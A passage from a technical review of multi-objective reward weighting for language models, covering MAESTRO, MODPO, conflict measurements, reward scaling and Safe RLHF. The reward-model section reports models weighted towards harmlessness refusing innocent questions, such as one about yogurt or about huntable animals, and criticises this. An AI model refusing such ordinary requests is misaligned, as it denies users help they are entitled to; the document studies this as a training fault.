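This solves the problem of units, but even a perfect model usually earns less at mixed weights than at the corners. For responses A, B and C from the earlier example, the best possible weighted sum is 0.9 at either corner and 0.6 at equal weights. More generally, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the best achievable weighted sum as a convex function of the weights, so between the corners it can fall below the straight line joining the corner values but never rise above it. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for reinforcement learning.

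Ranks do not remove the sag. Suppose the model gives the best available response at each of three weight vectors.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Response | Share beaten on helpfulness | Share beaten on harmlessness | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The model appears to perform worst at equal weights, so the adversary would shift training there, even though there is nothing left to improve. The smoothed version that MAESTRO uses gives the same order with smaller gaps. Ranks can also hide undertraining. If a model is equally unfunny at every weight vector, its average share on humour is still 0.5, so the adversary would not train humour more.

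Measuring regret directly would require knowing the best achievable result at each weight vector, which means training the separate models that MAESTRO is supposed to replace. A regret-based adversary can also get stuck on cases where regret can't be reduced further, even though the agent could still improve on others, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

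Lee and colleagues call their update a heuristic, motivated but not exactly justified by the minimax objective. They found that replacing the ranks with rewards rescaled by their known range hardly changed the fronts. They observed much lower returns near the centre than at the corners, and concluded that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts between objectives. But the sag alone would produce the same pattern. A drift to the centre should have hurt MAESTRO on humour and helpfulness, where centre-heavy sampling was the worst of the fixed choices, yet MAESTRO did well there. Perhaps the spread never moved far from its even start. A plot of the Dirichlet parameters during training would show whether it did.

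### Results and training cost

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with low-rank adapters on BeaverTails and on Anthropic's data. Their baselines included Bone Soups, a relative of Rewarded Soups that trains each specialist on an uneven mixture of objectives instead of a single one. They wrote their own version of Panacea because they had no code that worked in their set-up. The table shows averages over five runs for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. A return is the average weighted sum at one weight vector, and the last two columns give each method's lowest and highest returns.

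| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.92 |

MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume and the best worst-case return across weights, but three other methods have a higher maximum return. On humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO also has a larger hypervolume than Bone Soups (8.87 against 6.98) but a lower maximum return (2.19 against 2.49). The gap in maximum return probably arises at the corners, where all the weight is on one objective and the soup methods have a specialist model or something close to one. Someone who cares about only one objective may therefore be better off with a specialist. With three objectives, MAESTRO's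 front covered a wider region than those of the soup methods and Rewards-in-Context.

Training 11 separate models, one per weight vector, took 101.94 GPU hours. Judged visually from the plots, MAESTRO's front matches or exceeds theirs. Each separate model took about 9.3 GPU hours, as did each of the two specialists for Rewarded Soups, which is about the same as MAESTRO. MAESTRO saves compute by training one model instead of several, and training one model on a fixed spread of weights would save as much. Panacea also trains a single model, but in this comparison it went through the data more than once.

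The evidence for the adversary itself comes from comparing MAESTRO with three fixed spreads, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5), on Anthropic's data. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered the same range as (5, 5), the best of the three, with somewhat better trade-offs along it. On humour and helpfulness, it covered a wider range than any of them. No fixed spread did well on both pairs, so the adversary at least saves developers from having to search for a good spread. But these results are plots from one dataset, without hypervolumes, and the comparison includes only spreads that stay the same throughout training.

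A schedule that changes during training without an adversary would be a stronger baseline. Karouzos and Aletras use one for LambdaMix, which cycles through four vectors: the two corners, equal weights and one random draw. All four start at equal weights, and the corners and the random draw move outwards as training proceeds. By the 50th of 500 updates, each corner vector already puts 0.998 of its weight on a single objective.

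### Reward models not used in training

Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with other reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness to check whether the models had just learned the quirks of their own reward models. MAESTRO's front was still the outermost on both datasets. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods, which is unsurprising because Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models.

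The test also exposed a fault in one of the original reward models. On Anthropic's data, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. The problem affected every method, so users who asked for more harmlessness also got more pointless refusals. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is usually right. Even there, with all the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO refused to name animals that people can hunt for fun. At equal weights, it listed several and advised checking local laws and licences.

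The rescoring did not include humour, where MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume was larger. Humour scores came from a single classifier that scores short, casual replies higher than long explanations.

### A new pair of objectives

The prompt contains the weights and the names of the objectives, so an operator can ask a trained model for an objective it has never trained on. Lee and colleagues asked the model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness for humour and helpfulness, then asked the model trained on humour and helpfulness for harmlessness and helpfulness. Each covered most of a front on its new pair, with a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. They conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to use weights given in the prompt.

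The test is easier than it looks, because both pairs of objectives include helpfulness. A model that has learned to give shorter, less detailed answers as the helpfulness weight falls will probably also score higher on humour, given what the classifier rewards. A pair of two new objectives would be a better test.

### Little trade-off in summarisation

The third task was to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. MAESTRO came third on mean inner product, behind Panacea and Bone Soups. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight vector.

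They attribute this to a lack of conflict. The two reward models disagreed on 56% of response pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, so improving one score rarely lowers the other much. But the disagreement rate cannot be the whole explanation, because it was only slightly higher for humour and helpfulness, at 62%, and MAESTRO found a wide front there. The separately trained models are better evidence for a lack of conflict, since they also spread out only slightly after the swap. Gupta and colleagues found a clear trade-off in summaries from the same Reddit dataset, but one of their reward models favoured concise summaries and the other favoured comprehensive ones.

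## A test of whether a weight does what its number says

Changing the weights hardly affected MAESTRO's summaries, so it would help developers to know before training whether it will make much difference. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (September 2026), Tsoi and Dönmez of the University of Stuttgart tested whether two measurements that take little compute can predict when a pair of objectives will conflict. They also tested how well a few trained models can cover the weights between those they were trained on.

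### One model per weight

Tsoi and Dönmez used MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), a method from Zhou and colleagues that trains a separate model for each weight vector. On safety data, training each model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning.

MODPO extends DPO, which takes the formula for how a reward changes a model's probabilities and solves it for the reward. If a model is optimal for some reward, the reward gap between two responses equals βd, where d is the increase in the first response's log-probability from training minus the increase in the second's. DPO adjusts the model until βd, used as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts annotators' choices.

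For a model that is optimal for a weighted sum, βd equals w times the helpfulness gap plus (1 − w) times the gap on the second objective, m. Rearranging gives

helpfulness gap = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

A reward model trained beforehand supplies m. MODPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on helpfulness comparisons alone. Suppose response 1 scores 1 point higher than response 2 on helpfulness, so 73% of annotators call it more helpful, but 2 points lower on harmlessness. At w = 0.9, βd must be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the model learns to favour response 1. At w = 0.5, βd must be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model learns to favour response 2, even though most of its training labels favour response 1.

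MODPO therefore adds scores, whereas PARM's training weights the losses. Zhou and colleagues also trained language models with DPO on weighted losses, and MODPO consistently produced better fronts than this method on simulated labels.

### Conflict rate and score correlation

The first measurement is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs for which the preferred response differs between the two objectives. It requires only the labelled data. The second is the correlation between scores on the two objectives, which shows whether answers that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. To measure it, a reward model called ArmoRM scores the reference model's answers to 400 prompts on both objectives. The reference model has learned to imitate good answers but has had no preference training.

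Each of the seven pairs of objectives included helpfulness. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. Tsoi and Dönmez trained the HelpSteer verbosity pair twice, once to reward longer answers and once to reward shorter ones.

| Second objective | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
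|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 0.23 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

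The last column seems to count only clear gains over the reference model. With complexity, for example, both average scores rose at all five weights, though some of the gains in helpfulness were tiny.

Correctness and helpfulness improved together. Helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706 with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness. But concision and helpfulness traded off. Answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 on helpfulness at a helpfulness weight of 0.1, and averaged 275 words and scored 0.690 at a weight of 0.9.

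Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the measurements work on HelpSteer. The evidence is weaker than eight independent rows would provide, because the verbosity and concision rows use the same labels with the direction reversed, which is why their conflict rates add up to 1. The two measurements also give different predictions in both rows. The high conflict rate correctly predicted the trade-off with concision, but the fairly low rate for verbosity would suggest joint gains, which appeared at only one weight. The clearest successes are correctness and coherence, which raters barely distinguish from helpfulness.

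For those pairs, raising a weight also fails to raise the matching score. In the correctness experiment, increasing the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the helpfulness score from 0.702 to 0.668. Each model comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the drop, but there is no sign that a user who asked for more helpfulness would get it.

### How length and repetition distorted the scores

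On UltraFeedback, every trained model scored below the reference model on the second objective, although the measurements had suggested that all three pairs would improve together. The trained models also gave rambling answers. The reference model's answers averaged 234 words, while one of the instruction-following models averaged 972 and repeated a four-word sequence in 97% of its answers.

Tsoi and Dönmez had the models answer again with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any sequence of four tokens. The UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter, and their scores rose by about 0.14 on helpfulness and 0.13 on the second objective. The HelpSteer answers shrank by nearly half, but their scores hardly changed. The next table gives the UltraFeedback scores on the second objective, with the range across weights for the trained models.

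| Second objective | Reference | Trained models | Reference, repetition controlled | Trained models, repetition controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.532 | 0.392–0.424 | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.515 | 0.395–0.437 | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.602 | 0.419–0.507 | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

With repetition controlled, the trained models also beat the reference model on helpfulness at every weight. The measurements were therefore right about honesty and instruction-following. The trained models still scored below the reference model on truthfulness, and their scores fell further as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.2 to 0.8. This was hard to predict from either measurement, because the figures for truthfulness are close to those for honesty.

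It is unclear why the scores rose. Answering again changes the content as well as the length, so the new answers may be better, or ArmoRM, which scored both versions, may simply penalize repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than human ratings do. That is plausible, but the models trained on the two datasets also differed in other ways. The HelpSteer models started from LLaMA-2-7B and trained for 1,000 steps, while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca-7B and trained for 400, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of AI labels.

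Length also complicates a more direct test of the conflict rate. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the reward model for instruction-following twice, once on only the pairs where instruction-following conflicts with helpfulness and once on only the pairs where the two agree. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the conflicting pairs produced a model that scored slightly lower than the reference model on helpfulness (0.412 against 0.432) and about the same on instruction-following. That is close to a trade-off, but this model's answers averaged 212 words, compared with 676 for the model that used the agreeing pairs.

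The maximum length of the training examples also changed a weight's effect. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a helpfulness weight of 0.8 in the correctness experiment raised helpfulness by 0.047 over the reference model. With a limit of 512 tokens, which left out about two thirds of the data, the same weight lowered helpfulness by 0.005 relative to the reference model.

### Covering the weights in between

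The second study used helpfulness and harmlessness, with the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K data and Alpaca-7B. Tsoi and Dönmez trained six models, at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and tried two ways to approximate a model at each halfway weight. They either used the trained model with the nearest weight or averaged the adapters of the two neighbouring models, as Rewarded Soups does with specialists. They then trained a model directly at each halfway weight and compared the average scores.

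| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmfulness | Comparisons with no detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2 of 10 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 1 of 8 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 5 of 10 |

Across all the trained models, helpfulness scores ranged from −2.24 to 8.48 and harmfulness scores from −2.37 to 13.20. The error from averaging neighbours was about 10% of the range for helpfulness and 8% for harmfulness. The largest helpfulness error was at 0.9, where the averaged model scored 6.81 and the directly trained one 4.75. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither approach reliably matches direct training and recommend training directly when the exact behaviour matters.

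However, the directly trained models are an unreliable standard. Their helpfulness should rise with the weight on helpfulness, but it fell from 4.47 to 3.54 between weights of 0.6 and 0.7, and from 5.80 to 4.75 between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeat runs would show whether these dips are noise. An averaged model whose scores lie between its neighbours' cannot reproduce them, and they are undesirable anyway. At 0.3, the averaged model was more helpful and less harmful than the directly trained one. If harmfulness counts as a negative reward, the averaged model had the higher weighted sum at four of the five target weights.

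Equal steps in the weight also had unequal effects. Moving the helpfulness weight from 0 to 0.1 accounted for nearly a third of the total rise in harmfulness. Part of this jump may come from the training method. MODPO's formula divides by the weight, w, so it cannot handle a weight of zero, and Tsoi and Dönmez used an ordinary DPO model there. A mismatch in scale may also contribute, since the second objective's rewards enter MODPO's formula in whatever units its reward model uses.

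### Why a weight needs a scale

The earlier example had a dangerous answer A, a careful partial answer B and a refusal C. Suppose a new reward model measures helpfulness the same way but in different units, so every helpfulness score triples.

| Response | Helpful, tripled | Harmless | Sum at (0.5, 0.5), original scores | Sum at (0.5, 0.5), tripled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
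| B | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, A now wins instead of B, though neither the responses nor anyone's values have changed. A helpfulness weight of w on the tripled scores gives the same ranking as a weight of 3w/(1 + 2w) on the original scores, so 0.5 now has the effect that 0.75 had before. B now wins only when the helpfulness weight is between about 0.17 and 0.36, instead of between 0.375 and 0.625.

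When a reward model is trained on comparisons, a gap of 1 between two scores means that 73% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring response. This gives the scores a unit of sorts, but it measures agreement rather than importance. If annotators nearly always agree about which joke is funnier but often disagree about which answer is more harmful, humour scores will spread more widely than harm scores, and humour will have more influence at the same weight.

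Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several goals, have long known this problem. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. In a weighted sum, the ratio of the weights sets this trade-off. At equal weights, one point of helpfulness makes up for one point of harmlessness. After the tripling, a point of helpfulness represents only a third as much actual help, so under the same weights, a third as much help makes up for the same loss of harmlessness.

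*Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual from 2009, compares the problem to adding Celsius and Fahrenheit degrees. Its remedy is swing weighting. An analyst asks how much people value the swing from the worst available option to the best on one objective, compared with the swing on another, rather than how important each objective is in general. A car buyer who cares about price may give it a low weight if the cars on the shortlist differ by £200, and a higher one if they differ by £2,000. For the same reason, safety can get a lower weight than maintenance costs if all the cars are about equally safe.

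In the example, an analyst would ask whether the improvement in helpfulness from C to A matters more than the improvement in harmlessness from A to C. Suppose people value the first improvement half as much as the second. The weights are then one third for helpfulness and two thirds for harmlessness, applied to scores that run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. B gets 0.625 on both objectives. The weighted sums are 0.33 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.67 for C, so C, the refusal, narrowly ranks first. Tripling the raw helpfulness scores would not change the weights or the sums, because the question was about the responses themselves.

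A group can do the same. In the manual's procedure, the objective with the largest swing gets 100 points, and each participant privately writes down a number for every other objective. The participants who gave the highest and lowest numbers explain their reasons, and the group discusses them. The decision maker or a few participants with a broad view then decide the final weights.

People find it hard to adjust their weights when the range of options changes. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts set weights by importance alone. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected studies that measured how far people adjust. On the index used, 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none. Two of the studies averaged 0.34. In another, people scored 0.12 when they rated importance directly and 0.62 when they used swing weighting. Someone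 who types "80% harmless" into a prompt is rating importance directly, usually without seeing the available responses.

### What normalising the rewards fixes

AI developers often deal with the problem by normalising, or rescaling each objective's rewards to a common spread before applying the weights. This removes the effect of arbitrary units. If someone triples the helpfulness scores, their standard deviation triples too, so dividing by it restores the original ranking.

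But normalising makes the typical spread on every objective count equally. Suppose a model writes two answers to an innocent question. One scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.90 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.10 and 0.91. Normalising across these two answers makes both gaps the same size, so the answers tie at equal weights, and the less helpful one wins if harmlessness has slightly more weight.

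Monat gives a similar example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price, and each scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best. The cheapest car scores 7 overall and the most expensive scores 3, although the most expensive costs only $200 more and is better on fuel economy, performance and style. Monat recommends fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at values the decision maker would consider very bad and very good. For a language model, someone would have to decide which reference responses to use for the ends of each scale, and then keep them fixed so that a weight means the same thing when the prompts or the model change.

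Normalising rewards also does not determine how much priority each one should get. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a system that divides each reward by its standard deviation and then doubles the weight on covering the right topics. Its developers chose the factor of two based on how well the summaries scored in development tests.

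Another difficulty is that some objectives are much easier to satisfy than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens, and normalised the correctness and length rewards separately. With equal weights, the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test fell from 85.6% to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 53.1%. Cutting the length weight to three quarters or half of the correctness weight changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to one quarter made the model clearly less likely to stay within the limit.

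Changing the reward worked better than changing the weight. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were correct, accuracy rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were too long. With this rule, lowering the weight on length had a steady effect. A similar rule for safety might reward helpfulness only above some level of harmlessness. Unlike with a weight, no amount of helpfulness could then make up for falling below that level.

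### Which dials to offer

Tsoi and Dönmez argue that a dial between correctness and helpfulness would be a false choice, since one well-trained model serves both. They would offer a dial only where objectives compete for the same responses. The decision-analysis manual notes that people can agree on an option without agreeing on the weights, which supports part of this argument. People have little reason to argue about the weights if every weight leads to much the same model.

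But the averages can hide conflicts that matter. A conflict rate of 0.027 between correctness and helpfulness means that in about 570 of the 21,184 pairs that raters had judged on both, they found the less correct answer more helpful. Some users may want a say in those cases. Truthfulness is a more serious example. A developer who relied on its high correlation and fairly low conflict rate with helpfulness would have judged the two compatible and not given users a dial for it. Users would then have received a more helpful but less truthful model without being asked.

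Tsoi and Dönmez propose using the measurements only to flag candidate pairs, and letting the people affected choose which trade-offs a deployed system should offer. They call that choice a matter of governance, beyond the scope of their study. The manual takes a similar view of the weights. It can help a group express its preferences consistently, but it treats whose preferences count most as a political question.

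## Two systems whose weights change during training

MAESTRO changes how often a model trains on each weight vector but leaves the weights in each prompt as written. Two other systems change the weighting itself while a single model trains. Lu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) do this to speed up learning and to reach trade-offs that fixed weights miss. *Safe RLHF* (preprint 2023, published 2024) does it to keep average harm below a limit that people have set.

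### Outcomes that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a model can produce only three outcomes, which score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Like response D in the discussion of Panacea, the middle outcome is on the Pareto front, but no weight vector selects it, because its weighted sum is always 0.4 and one of the other two always has a weighted sum of at least 0.5.

Lu and colleagues explain this with the supporting hyperplane theorem. On a graph with one objective on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an outcome. It is then a supporting line, with no outcomes beyond it. (With three or more objectives, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.) Here the outer edge of the set runs straight from (1, 0) to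 (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5). The middle outcome lies behind that edge, so the line always passes it before reaching one of the extremes.

The usual reply, given in the proof for Panacea, is that an even random mixture of the extremes averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle outcome. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the averages such policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a policy can reach any point on the front between two neighbouring corners by randomising in at most one situation.

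Even then, the weights do not determine which mixture to use. At equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 0.5, and at any other weights one extreme has the highest sum. A developer who wants the even mixture has to set the proportions directly.

Mixing is reasonable when gains and losses even out for the same person, as might happen when some answers are a little long and others a little short. It is unacceptable when each response has to meet a standard, since refusing one user does not make up for giving another dangerous instructions. It is also hard to defend when two people ask the same medical question once each and chance decides who gets the useful answer. In such cases developers need the middle outcome in each response, not just on average, and the objection to weighted sums holds.

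Lu and colleagues add that training a language model involves a highly non-convex mapping from parameters to objectives. This is true, and it means that training can get stuck at a poor result under any weights, fixed or changing, but it doesn't imply that the front curves inwards.

### A bonus for extending the front

Their experiments mostly train Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. Simple rules score each response for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A response is accurate if it matches the known answer. Its conciseness score depends on how its length compares with the average of earlier responses, and its clarity score on whether it contains explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".

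The hypervolume method keeps the weights that people chose. After each update, the program tests the new checkpoint (the model as it stands at that point in training) on validation problems and measures how much its scores add to the hypervolume of the best checkpoints so far. It then multiplies the weighted sum of every response in the next batch by

multiplier = 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume)

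The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the stored checkpoints scored (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new one scores (0.4, 0.4). With a reference point of (0, 0), the new checkpoint adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the multiplier is 0.74. If the new checkpoint had added nothing, the multiplier would be 0.5.

The method therefore identifies a checkpoint that no weighted sum would select. But it applies the same multiplier to every objective, so the next update still pushes towards a higher weighted sum at the original weights, and the multiplier can at most strengthen that push.

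### Whether the multiplier survives normalisation

The multiplier may have almost no effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the three training algorithms that Lu and colleagues use. GRPO has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares them. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours it, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the division as a scaling coefficient that all responses in the group share.

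Four responses with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so their advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Doubling the rewards doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

Lu and colleagues trained with verl, an open-source library, according to the paper's appendix. By default, verl's GRPO code divides by the standard deviation, although a switch turns this off. The appendix lists many settings but not this one. If Lu and colleagues kept the default, the multiplier cancelled. A small effect could remain if the reward included the penalty for leaving the starting model, because the multiplier doesn't scale that penalty, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001.

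They did find that a multiplier of zero led to longer and worse answers, so they set a floor of 0.5. This is compatible with cancellation, because if every reward in a group is zero, every advantage is zero too, and only the other terms in the training objective can change the model. Any multiplier above zero would give the usual advantages.

The other two algorithms are REINFORCE and RLOO. The library's closest match to REINFORCE is REINFORCE++, which rescales advantages across the whole batch, so the multiplier would cancel there too. RLOO only subtracts the average reward of the other responses. In the example, doubling the rewards raises the best response's advantage from 0.67 to 1.33, so RLOO is the clearest test of the method.

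The next table compares fixed weights with the hypervolume method. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints on that run's front.

| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy, fixed → method | Length in tokens, fixed → method | Clarity, fixed → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, more weight on accuracy | 0.832 → 0.850 | 701 → 619 | 0.962 → 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 → 0.825 | 687 → 683 | 0.935 → 0.955 |
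| GRPO, less weight on accuracy | 0.837 → 0.840 | 650 → 731 | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| RLOO, more weight on accuracy | 0.827 → 0.829 | 677 → 813 | 0.965 → 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 → 0.823 | 720 → 639 | 0.940 → 0.955 |
| RLOO, less weight on accuracy | 0.830 → 0.843 | 565 → 700 | 0.967 → 0.980 |

The method improved all three objectives in one GRPO setting and one RLOO setting. In the balanced GRPO setting, clarity rose but accuracy fell by 0.007, which is fewer than four questions because the test used only part of MATH500. With RLOO, responses became 20% and 24% longer in the two unbalanced settings, although conciseness was one of the objectives.

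If the multiplier did cancel under GRPO, the runs with and without it were nearly the same experiment, and the gaps in the first three rows are mostly due to chance. The gaps in accuracy and clarity under RLOO are about as large, so they would also be weak evidence.

### Weights that follow the gradients

The gradient method needs no weights from people. It starts with equal weights and changes them at every update. For each objective, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. The objective's influence is the inner product of its own gradient with the sum of all the gradients. It is large if the objective still has a lot to gain, or if improving it would also improve the others. The update is

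new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(η · influenceᵢ / μ)

where η is a step size and μ limits how far the weights can move. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a toy model with two parameters, equal starting weights and η/μ = 0.1, one update might look like this.

| Objective | Gradient | Influence | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.35 |
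| Conciseness | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.23 |

The gradients add up to (2, 3), so accuracy's influence is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The weights moved the same way in the real experiment. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that the model learned to be concise early, while its accuracy still needed to improve.

The appendix derives this rule from the goal of improving the unweighted sum of the objectives. The method therefore still contains a value judgement, that a point on one objective is worth a point on any other. By that standard the outcome (0.4, 0.4), with a sum of 0.8, is worse than either extreme, so the objection that motivated the method still applies to it. The method also depends on the units of the rewards. Tripling the accuracy rewards in the example would raise accuracy's influence from 7 to 51.

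Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes have a finite sum. The bound grows exponentially with that sum, so it prevents weights of zero but still allows very small ones.

In the main comparison, the gradient method with GRPO matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights while producing shorter and clearer answers. With REINFORCE, it raised the best accuracy from 0.764 to 0.802. However, Lu and colleagues had changed the learning-rate schedule and switched off a safeguard against large updates for these tests, and the fixed-weight models wrote longer answers than in the hypervolume tests. The table compares the gradient method with the fixed weights that favour conciseness and clarity, under both sets of training settings.

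| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, settings of the gradient tests | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| GRPO | Gradient method | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| GRPO | Fixed, settings of the hypervolume tests | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| RLOO | Fixed, settings of the gradient tests | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient method | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |
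| RLOO | Fixed, settings of the hypervolume tests | 0.830 | 565 | 0.967 |

Under the earlier settings, fixed weights perform nearly as well as the gradient method when both use GRPO. With RLOO, fixed weights produce responses that are more accurate and concise but slightly less clear. A developer might gain as much from tuning the learning rate as from changing the weights during training.

The gradient method reached its Pareto front in 6.1 fewer updates on average, out of about 70. But a run took 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method on the same eight GPUs.

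Neither method helped much with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell whenever their answers became shorter. Lu and colleagues call this a fundamental conflict and leave it to future work to decide which objective should come first. Their methods work best when a model can improve on every objective at once, but people have the least reason to care about the weights in that case.

### Discounting losses on one objective

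Other researchers have since built on the same idea. *SPARD* (2026) adjusts reward weights according to learning progress and also changes how much each part of the training data counts. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, keep the weights that people chose but let training ignore part of a drop in one objective when the others gain enough. They argue that training otherwise settles for a cautious compromise and misses a better one that it could reach by accepting a temporary drop.

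Suppose a choice of token has an advantage of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, and each objective has a weight of 0.5. The ordinary weighted sum is 0.5. With its temperature set to 1, the method multiplies the negative harmlessness advantage by 2/(1 + e²), or about 0.24, which raises the sum to 0.88. The discount shrinks as there is less to gain from overriding an objective.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B at equal weights, another language model gave this method average scores of 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. The strongest rival that also balanced both objectives scored 5.18 and 8.87. So the discount did not make the finished model more harmful there. But with only two objectives, the formula for the discount doesn't depend on the weights. Someone who puts 0.9 on harmlessness gets the same discount on harm as someone who puts 0.1 on it, although the loss still counts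 for more in the final sum at the higher weight.

### Safe RLHF and the weight that keeps to a limit

*Safe RLHF*, by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, treats harm more strictly. People set a limit on harm, and training adjusts the weight to keep the model within it.

An ordinary reward model can't support a limit, because adding ten to all its scores leaves its rankings unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels fix its zero point, so a positive cost means that an answer is probably harmful and a negative cost means that it is probably safe.

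Separating the questions also made them easier to answer. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The original aim was to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and put the limit on the average cost instead:

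maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

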